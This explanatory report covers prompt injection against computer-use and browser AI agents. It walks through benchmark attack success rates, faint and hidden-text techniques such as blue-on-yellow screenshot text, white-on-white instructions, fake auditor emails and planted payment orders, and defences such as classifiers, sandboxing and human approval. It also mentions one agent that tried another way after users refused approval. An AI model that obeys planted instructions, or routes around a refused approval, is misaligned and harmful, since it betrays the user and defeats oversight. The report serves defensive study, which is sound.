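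Cao and colleagues also added a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, telling the agent not to obey anything on the screen that didn't match the user's intent. Across four agents, the warning lowered the rates on some platforms and raised them on others, with no significant effect overall. One possible reason is that the planted request can resemble the user's own. An agent that regards the auditor's question as part of answering emails won't notice a mismatch. Simple warnings against pop-ups had failed in much the same way in 2024.

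### Newer models in a mixed web and desktop test

In *VPI-Bench*, the planted text often sits in a pop-up, which an attacker can't normally add to someone else's website. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) allows planted text only where any user can write, such as in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. Its test environment connects a full Ubuntu desktop to isolated copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The attack begins on the web and does its damage on the desktop, without putting any real computer or website at risk.

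The benchmark pairs nine ordinary tasks, such as installing a program from instructions found online, with 24 attacker goals. Each pair has four versions, which makes 864 cases. After each run, a program checks the state of the computer, for example whether a file is gone. An attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs.

The researchers first placed each agent directly on the page with the planted text. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 66.2%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's tool, the figures were 64.4% and 42.9%. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's Operator, at 7.6%, because it often paused to ask the user for approval or to report a suspected injection. When the researchers simulated an inattentive user who approved everything, attacks on Operator succeeded in 30.9% of cases.

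Attempts to steal files never succeeded through the forum or the file-sharing site, although most of the agents often tried. Through the chat service, where sending a file takes fewer steps, the success rate reached 33% for one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The newer models were run only in a second test, which used 50 of the cases where attacks had worked best and required the agents to find the page themselves. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts and leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the planted text.

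| Agent | Never reached the text | Recognised the attack | Attack succeeded | Success among runs that reached the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, everything approved | 11 | 0 | 21 of 50 (42%) | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 0 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 86% |
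| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 50% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that agents become more dangerous as they become more capable, unless their defences also improve. The table partly supports this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided 15 attacks only because it failed to navigate to the injected text. When runs that never reached the text are excluded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer looks worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though ten of its runs ended abruptly and the attacks in them might otherwise have succeeded. Opus 4.5 was the most vulnerable by either measure.

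Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in half the cases and carried it out completely in the other half, so its safety in this test depended entirely on noticing the attack. Since the 50 cases were chosen because attacks had worked so well in them, it would probably carry out a smaller share of attacks across all 864. The results don't include Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

The researchers also tried a warning in the system prompt on these 50 cases. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on Operator with everything approved still succeeded about half the time. Without the warning, the rates had been 100% and 94% when the agents started on the page with the planted text. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the warning helped here, but far from enough. Two detection tools each found at most 30% of the planted texts, and a model that Meta had trained to resist injections still followed about half of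 them.

### Text too faint for people to notice

The texts in both benchmarks are easy for a person to read. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025), a report from the browser company Brave, demonstrates an attack that even an attentive user would probably miss. The attack targeted Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whose assistant can take a screenshot of a page and answer questions about it. The page contained an image with instructions in faint light blue text on a yellow background, and the assistant followed them using the browser's tools. Brave couldn't determine whether a separate OCR program had read the text, because Comet's code isn't public.

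Web designers measure how well text stands out with a contrast ratio:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, each from 0 to 1. Black on white has a ratio of 21, and two identical colours have a ratio of 1. Blue light contributes only about 7% of perceived brightness, so text that differs from its background mainly in blue can have a ratio close to 1. A model receives separate values for red, green and blue, and the difference in blue may be large. This probably explains why combining light blue and yellow worked.

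An agent cannot see white text on an identical white background in a screenshot, because the text's pixels are the same as those around it. The text can only reach an agent that also receives the page's code or extracted text.

The same report describes the opposite weakness in another AI browser, Fellou, which somewhat resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. Asking Fellou to open a page was enough to expose its model to those instructions, because the browser automatically sent the page's content to the model.

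Brave reported the flaw in Fellou on August 20, 2025, and the one in Comet on October 1, and published both on October 21. Its timeline lists no fix or reply from either company. Brave also found an injection flaw in Opera's Neon browser and temporarily withheld the details at Opera's request. Chaikin and Sahib show that such attacks can work but give no success rates. Brave competes with all three browsers.

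### Hidden code and visible text

Much of the text that people plant for AI systems never appears in a screenshot. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) put six instructions on a made-up council web page about bin collections. Five were hidden, for instance as white text on a white background or in an image's description, and the sixth was a visible note to AI assistants. Programs that extract a page's text returned four of the six, including three hidden ones. An agent that works only from screenshots would have received only the visible note.

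Documents can also differ from their screenshots. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and an optional challenge. The PDF's extractable text included another problem that was invisible on the page, so a screenshot wouldn't have shown it. Claude and Codex both noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Hidden text has also turned up outside experiments. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports white-on-white text in a US court filing.

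### Planted text on public websites

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the largest independent count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions and checked the matches. They found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Including two other sources, they found 15,387 instructions.

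| Where the instruction was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In parts of the page that browsers never display | 10,779 | 70.1% |
| In the page's content, but hidden from people | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| Visible on the page | 236 | 1.5% |
| Gone or unreachable at the time of the check | 1,669 | 10.8% |

The visible share probably slightly understates how many of the instructions screen agents can read. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum in accessibility guidelines. People can still read text somewhat below that level, and a model may be able to read fainter text than people can. The search also couldn't find instructions inside images, such as the one that fooled Comet.

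More than half of the planted instructions were meant to disrupt AI systems, mainly by making them produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted content, 3,100 to expose bots and 1,500 to promote a product, a website or a person. Most of the instructions weren't aimed at an agent's user, and only 13 were meant to obtain secrets. Some GitHub projects use hidden text to coordinate their own agents, a practice that *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines alongside attacks.

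The instructions rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The models followed the instructions 3.9% of the time when given plain text (8% for small models) and 1.1% when given the page's code. None of the models received a screenshot or had tools to act with, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from the two benchmarks.

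Google searched the same kind of archive and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few instructions to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual website owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish how many there were, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

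Security companies describe more serious cases. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, includes a page with 24 injection attempts meant to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer, and another with a hidden instruction to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, fake software documentation told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key from the attacker. Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 models, and the agent made the purchase when running on four of them. The attackers had moved the text off the screen or put it in metadata, so an agent that used only screenshots would have missed it.

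Unit 42 reports that 37.8% of the planted instructions in its data were visible text, compared with 1.5% in the independent count. Unit 42 used data from its own monitoring and doesn't give the number of pages, so nobody outside the company can work out why the figures differ. It may not have checked how each page looks in a browser, or it may have seen a different part of the web.

Almost all the evidence of criminal use comes from companies that sell protection against it. Unit 42 recommends its parent company's products in the same report. Forcepoint, whose ten examples from live websites appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, is also a security company. Anyone can check the examples by looking at the web pages, and the independent count confirms that planted text is real. But there is much less proof of harm.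 Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text deceived an AI advertising reviewer in actual use, and Zscaler's own agent made the payments in its test.

Interest among criminals may still be growing. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that they are developing tools for such attacks. Scans of public websites would miss many of the places where criminals might use these tools. The archive that Google and Khodayari and colleagues searched contains no private email or chat messages, so their counts would not include an email like the false auditor's. Anthropic's computer-use agents did worst on email and chat in Cao and colleagues' tests.

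## Training and filtering against planted screen content, 2024 to 2026

Developers first tried adding warnings to an agent's instructions, but in tests from 2024 onwards these worked poorly against pop-ups and planted messages. Anthropic now relies more on training Claude to resist planted instructions and on separate detectors that scan what the agent sees. Both have improved a great deal since the first browser pilots of 2025, though how much depends heavily on the test.

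### Training on simulated pages

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to resist prompt injection. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Claude works on simulated web pages and programs that contain planted instructions, and earns a reward when it recognises the instructions and refuses to follow them.

If a simulated invoice page contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the payment to a different account, Claude would earn the reward for paying the supplier and ignoring the instruction. The reward presumably also has to depend on finishing the task, because otherwise the model could learn to ignore everything written on a page.

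A model trained to resist planted instructions keeps that resistance in any tool a developer builds around it, without using extra time or tokens. But training only makes the model less likely to obey them, and an attacker may find wording or a situation that the training didn't cover.

### Classifiers that scan screenshots

An injection classifier is a separate detector that looks for planted instructions in whatever enters the model's context. Anthropic's classifiers, which it also calls probes, look for deceptive interface elements, commands hidden in page text and instructions inside images. They run at the same time as the model, so they add almost no delay, and Anthropic doesn't charge for them.

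According to Anthropic's current documentation, when a classifier flags a screenshot, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user before acting on it. If the bookkeeper's agent opens the false auditor's email, the classifier should prompt Claude to notice that the bookkeeper never asked it to send bank details to anyone. A false alarm causes fairly little disruption, because the classifier doesn't stop the agent and Claude can check and carry on. But the final decision stays with the model the attacker is trying to mislead, which is a weakness.

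Anthropic says the classifiers don't suit every use, such as agents that run with no one available to answer when they stop to ask a question. Developers can ask its support team to turn the classifiers off.

The classifiers run automatically only with Anthropic's official computer use tool. Many developers define their own screenshot and click tools, and in May 2026 Anthropic said that its classifiers didn't run on those requests. It invited these developers to register their interest. It still recommends telling the model that text on web pages and in emails doesn't come from the user, as one of several layers of defense.

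A classifier also has nothing to flag on an invoice that shows a false account number but contains no instructions.

### SnapGuard: a detector without a large model

A developer without access to Anthropic's classifiers could ask a second large model to inspect every screenshot, but this is slow. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs less computation and runs on an ordinary processor, using one visual signal and one text-based signal.

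The visual signal measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot. If g is the size of the brightness change at a pixel, the score is

score = average of g² − (average of g)²

SnapGuard gives a high score to a busy page with photographs, text and buttons, and a low score to a page with a few hard edges on a plain background. It treats a score below 4,450 as suspicious because, Du and colleagues argue, planted content tends to suppress local variation. The two harmless examples in the paper score about 17,000, and the two malicious ones score 457 and 2,672. But many legitimate pages are plain too, and a payment form on a white background might well get a low score.

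For the text signal, SnapGuard reads the screenshot with Tesseract, inverts the nearly white areas (brightness above 240 out of 255), and reads it again. If faint text with a brightness of 235 is on a white background of 255, inversion turns the background black and leaves the text unchanged, so the difference between them grows from 20 levels to 235. Text with a brightness of 250 is also inverted, so it stays only five levels from its background. SnapGuard then searches both readings for fixed patterns, such as requests for passwords, invitations to click a link, and orders to drop the user's task.

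Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 malicious images from eight existing attacks and 948 harmless ones. It caught 66% of the attacks on average and raised a false alarm on 9% of the harmless images. GPT-4o, prompted to look for attacks, caught 55% and raised no false alarms. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.50 for GPT-4o.

The averages hide a large difference between kinds of attack.

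| Images | Flagged by SnapGuard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pop-ups (2024 study) | 70% | 84% |
| *VPI-Bench*, computer use | 81% | 93% |
| *VPI-Bench*, browser use | 82% | 89% |
| Planted posts on user forums | 71% | 92% |
| Hidden page elements | 80% | 80% |
| Pages with computed pixel changes | 53% | 0% |
| Altered product images on their own | 75% | 4% |
| The same kind of attack in a screenshot | 13% | 0% |
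| Harmless images containing text | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

GPT-4o was better than SnapGuard at catching readable commands, which are the easiest attack to carry out. SnapGuard's average was higher because it caught pixel changes that GPT-4o couldn't detect. But SnapGuard flagged screenshots with altered product images, one kind of pixel change, about as often as harmless screenshots, so its alarms wouldn't help identify that attack.

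In a task with a hundred screenshots, SnapGuard would add about three minutes and raise about 14 false alarms, while GPT-4o would add 24 minutes. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a newer one might be faster or more accurate. Reading the text takes almost all of SnapGuard's time, and replacing Tesseract with a vision-language model raised the time to about 16 seconds per screenshot with almost no gain.

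Five detectors designed for plain text did much worse when Du and colleagues gave them text that an OCR model had extracted from the images. The best caught 29% of the attacks, and the other four caught 7% or less. Extracting the text took an average of 79 seconds per image.

### Resistance figures from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic tests its models against planted instructions and publishes separate results for browser and computer use. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it compared the safeguards from its original browser pilot with an improved set. An automated attacker tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered, so failing to find the malicious page did not improve a model's score. The table shows the results from Anthropic's chart.

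| Model in the browser | No safeguards | Pilot safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The pilot safeguards prevented between 5% and 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The improved ones prevented at least 80%.

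Computer use was still much more vulnerable to attack in early 2026. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two rates are probably the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, since they match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's figures, gives single-attempt rates of 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview.

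In July 2026, Anthropic published its most detailed results in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's tests published at its release. The computer-use test used Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios.

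The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The models reasoned before acting. In the computer-use test, the safeguards were the classifiers that scan incoming content. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Model | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, classifiers on | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
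|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

On the desktop, changing the model helped far more than adding the classifiers. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut successful attempts by 92%, while turning on the classifiers for Opus 4.8 cut them by 28% and didn't reduce the number of vulnerable scenarios. Training is a likely reason for the gap between the models, but they differ in other ways too.

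In the browser, auto mode stopped nearly all attacks, even for Mythos 5, which was very vulnerable without it. The published results don't separate the effects of auto mode's two parts, so the second classifier, which checks actions, may account for much of the protection. An agent built with Anthropic's computer use tool gets the classifiers that scan screenshots, and the browser results with auto mode may be a poor guide to how well that agent would resist attacks.

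Resistance in one setting is also a poor predictor of resistance in another. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models on the desktop but almost the least resistant in the browser. Reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered Sonnet 5's attack success rate on the desktop from 6.04% to 2.25%, but Opus 4.8's rate in the browser was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, alongside OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. These are compatible, because even if the scenarios were a random sample of similar situations, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such situations (the upper 95% confidence limit). The rate in real use could be higher, since attackers don't choose situations at random.

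Fewer detailed figures are available for the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the model's behavioural differences, which may be related. If a bookkeeper pastes a supplier's email into a request, the supplier's words appear to come from the bookkeeper, and a classifier that scans only tool results wouldn't check them.

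Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 for prompt injection with a fallback in place, so the older Opus 4.8 could answer when a safety classifier blocked a request. This setup is closer to what users get, but the results describe a mixture of two models, and Opus 4.8 had the highest attack success rates of the four models in the July tests. The system card for Fable 5.2 has its own section on prompt injection, according to the contents of Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The figures there are a better guide to Fable 5.2 than assuming that it matches Opus 5.

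Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked against several models, in 28 scenarios that cover coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% against the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Claude had no extra safeguards, while the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because participants in the competition had developed attacks against it. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

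Independent results can be far worse than a developer's own. In Anthropic's browser test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. In Liao and colleagues' test, 38 of 46 attacks succeeded, but the test used cases where attacks had worked especially well, and neither figure is a general failure rate for the model.

### How a small rate grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

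1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a false invoice has a 1% chance of fooling the bookkeeper's agent, an attacker who sends 10 has a 9.6% chance of at least one success. The chance passes 50% at 69 invoices and reaches 63% at 100 and 87% at 200.

The formula assumes independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. Real attempts are rarely independent. In an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

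The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. On the desktop, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. All 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where 7.5% of the 200 attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, about nine would have had at least one success after 200 attempts.

With the classifiers on, seven of the 200 attempts (3.5%) in that scenario still worked. An attacker who found this scenario would have about an even chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, while one who kept trying the other 13 scenarios might never succeed. The average rate therefore overstates the risk to most users and understates it for those whose work resembles the weak scenario.

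Attempts can also depend on each other in the opposite way, since an attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts than on the first.

### Changing the image before the model reads it

Image-level defences alter every screenshot slightly to break patterns that an attacker computed pixel by pixel. A program might compress the screenshot, blur it, or shrink it by a random amount. These changes do almost nothing against readable commands, which stay as legible as any other text on the page.

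Compression worked well against Seip and Hein's altered product photos, but the attack regained much of its success once they accounted for compression when calculating the alterations. Compression can also damage small text, such as a decimal point.

Blurring a screenshot can also remove details the agent needs while leaving an attacker's text readable. A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three square around it. On a white background, a black decimal point one pixel wide becomes a pale grey square of nine pixels, each 89% as bright as white. A bookkeeping agent could then miss the decimal point in "1,480.00" but still read a planted sentence in ordinary large letters.

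Random resizing should disturb patterns that depend on exact alignment, such as those in image-scaling attacks. If a program picks a new width between 1,100 and 1,456 pixels for each screenshot, the attacker can't know which pixels will affect the resized image, but digits that are 9 pixels high at the largest size may shrink to less than 7. The program also has to convert each click using the scaling factor for that screenshot. Varying the resizing method would probably reduce accuracy less, since Anthropic found no difference in click accuracy between common methods, though small text might still be harder to read. An attacker could respond by computing a pattern that works across many sizes and methods, though this is harder.

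The JailGuard detector makes several slightly altered copies of an image, gives each to a model and raises an alarm if the answers differ, on the theory that small changes disrupt attacks more easily than ordinary pictures. In Du and colleagues' test, it caught only 8% of attacks. It flagged 45% of the altered product images but also 54% of harmless images containing text, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. It took about six seconds per image.

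Du and colleagues also added random noise to the images to imitate poor display conditions. SnapGuard's F1 score stayed at about 0.8 even with strong noise. This suggests that a detector can keep working on degraded screenshots, but it doesn't show whether an agent could still read an account number on them.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative once developers have trained their models and detectors to resist it. Anthropic stopped reporting one Gray Swan benchmark because several generations of Claude had scored at or near the maximum. The company warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which found that stronger attacks adapted to prompt injection defences got past them.

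Attacks using pop-ups and altered product photos also became more effective again when researchers adapted them to a defence. SnapGuard hasn't been tested against adapted attacks, since all eight attacks in its evaluation predate the defence. Someone who studied its fixed text patterns and single visual threshold could probably work around them easily.

Anthropic's tests are adaptive, but the attacker doesn't always practise on the model being tested. In the coding part of the July tests, Shade developed its attacks against earlier models and then used them on the newer ones. This may make a new model look more resistant than it would against an attacker that had practised on it. Anthropic had previously reported results from a live programme that paid outsiders to attack its latest model, but the programme for Opus 5 was still being set up when the system card came out.

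Anthropic replies that its tests deliberately favour the attacker in other ways. Shade can optimise its attacks for the exact test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and is more likely to be detected after repeated failures.

This reply is reasonable for a custom agent inside one company but weaker for popular products, because an attacker can subscribe to the same agent, practise in private and publish only an attack that works. Anthropic itself points out that one planted text on a public page can reach every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to try repeatedly against any single user. Agents that run the same model would probably react similarly, so a page that fools one may fool a large share of the others.

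## Limiting what a misread screen can cause, 2025 to 2026

Training and classifiers still let some attacks through, and they don't stop an agent from misreading a digit. Developers therefore have to assume that an agent will sometimes act on a mistaken reading of the screen. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking, which is a strict standard given that people also make mistakes with bank accounts. A more practical aim is to keep the worst outcome tolerable through limits outside the model, which hold even when the model is completely deceived.

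### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic advises developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions. Anthropic's reference program runs a small Linux desktop inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own programs and files. OpenAI recommends an isolated desktop or a fresh browser profile, which has no saved passwords or logged-in sessions. The hidden payment form that Jones and colleagues used against Operator relied on a logged-in session, so the same click in a fresh profile would not have made a payment.

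The bookkeeper's agent has to log in to the bank to pay invoices, and Anthropic warns that logging in makes a successful injection more harmful. If the bank offers these options, the bookkeeper could restrict the agent's login to paying saved suppliers, give it a low daily limit, or let it only prepare payments for someone else to release. Restricting payments to saved suppliers would stop a payment to an unknown account, whether an attacker planted the account number or the agent misread it.

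OpenAI also recommends a list of permitted sites and actions. If the list included only the bank and the accounting system, the agent couldn't follow a fake pop-up to a fraudulent website. But if the agent also has to answer emails, the list wouldn't stop it from replying to the false auditor, because the email site would have to be permitted too. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, which is sensible because a web page can read each keystroke before anyone clicks "Submit".

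Limits on steps, time or cost can stop an agent that is stuck or off task, but they don't prevent a wrong payment that takes only one click. Logs don't prevent it either, though they can help someone reverse the payment in time. A useful log uses data from the browser, rather than the model's description of its actions, to record which control received the click and what the form contained.

### Whether people notice a bad request

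Both companies advise developers to have a person confirm important actions. This helps only if the person can recognise a bad request. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who hasn't followed the earlier steps.

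They gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
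| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests, and they were probably more alert than they would be at work, where bad requests are rare.

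The summaries in the user study were always correct. In a separate test, a program that produces such summaries detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of runs with a harmful result fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The program tracks which files were used to make others by following named operations such as sending a file, so it would be harder to use with an agent whose log contains only clicks at screen positions.

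Twelve decisions are too few to show what happens when people get tired. At 33 seconds each, confirming a hundred actions would take 55 minutes, and few people would read the last request as carefully as the first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

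*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks for approval five hundred times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times, because each request uses some of the reviewer's attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which covers software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could then stop asking about actions that users had approved without reading the requests. Refusing may not stop the agent either, since one practitioner reported that it tried another way after several refusals.

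People also overlook attacks when nobody asks them to approve anything. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised chat agents. In one example, a hidden note in a CV changed the ranking of job candidates. Afterwards, 8.6% of those who had seen only a general disclaimer said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual, compared with 20% of those who had a constant reminder and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the output looked suspicious. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain, but all three rates are low.

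Supervision still has some value. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks on manipulative web pages by themselves and eight while overseeing Operator. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

For the bookkeeper, one confirmation per payment would probably work better than one per click. Each confirmation request should show the account number entered in the form beside the one in the bookkeeper's records. An ordinary program should fetch both numbers, because a model that misread the invoice could repeat its mistake in the request.

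### A check at the moment of the click

A program can also check each click without asking anyone. OpenAI demonstrates this with a sample driver, the code that carries out the model's actions. The model has to open the details of a parcel on a small web page, and the driver permits only screenshots and a plain left click on one control. When the model asks to click at (x, y), the driver gets the control's current position from the browser and tests whether

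left ≤ x < left + width and top ≤ y < top + height

It runs this test when deciding whether to allow the action and again just before clicking. Suppose the "Pay" button spans 1400 to 1480 pixels across and 700 to 740 down, and the model chooses (1440, 720). The first test passes. A banner then loads and pushes the form down 60 pixels, so the button now starts at 760. The second test fails, and the driver stops with an error instead of clicking whatever is now at that point.

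The test has a gap, because an element's position doesn't reveal whether something else covers it. If a pop-up appears directly over "Pay", the button hasn't moved, so the test passes and the pop-up gets the click. A developer could close most of this gap by also checking which element the browser has on top at that point, which should reveal the invisible frames used in clickjacking as well. The developer also has to know in advance which control the agent may click, which is easy for a payment form but much harder for a request to find a good hotel.

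Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, built a program that watches the page while the model is choosing an action and records changes to its elements, text and layout. If anything relevant has changed by the time the model answers, the program cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on an agent built from an earlier OpenAI sample app, with ten runs on each of nine constructed pages and five real websites. Without the program, the agent acted on outdated information at least once on all 14 pages and sites, but with it the agent never did. A written warning to watch for page changes made no difference.

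The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the time a change could go unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13. The test was a weaker measure of how useful the agent remains. A cancelled action counted as a success and every test page changed, so an agent that never clicked would also have scored perfectly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless changes can cause unnecessary pauses.

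Desktop programs often provide no page to watch, but software can compare screenshots instead. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a program that takes a new screenshot just before a planned click and compares the 160-by-160-pixel square around the click point with the same square in the model's screenshot. It cancels the click if the squares' structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, is below 0.92. This check catches a window that has moved in front of the button. It misses an overlay in a far corner, which wouldn't receive the click, and a hidden form, which doesn't change the visible pixels.

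### Reading the picture or the page structure

Checks on web pages depend on page structure, which contains different information from a screenshot. A text extractor can read text hidden in a page's code, but a screenshot does not show it. *Building Browser Agents* recounts a demonstration by Brave in which such text made Perplexity's Comet fetch one-time passwords from email when the user had only asked for a summary of the page. Words inside a picture appear in the screenshot, while a text extractor gets at most a written description of the image. A screenshot also shows when an overlay covers a button, which a list of the page's controls may not.

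Agents act more reliably on a changing page when they use its structure to choose what to click. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on their 14 cases. In the five cases where the layout changed, the three agents that chose elements by name were never misled, while the seven that clicked on coordinates failed every time. One of those seven, Midscene, also read page structure, but that wasn't enough because it still clicked on coordinates.

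Naming the element didn't help when its meaning changed. All ten agents failed every case in which a price or other value changed, or a code expired. In one case, the user wanted a ticket for at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy, but the purchase button itself stayed the same. Page structure also did little to protect agents from deceptive pop-ups in tests by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues.

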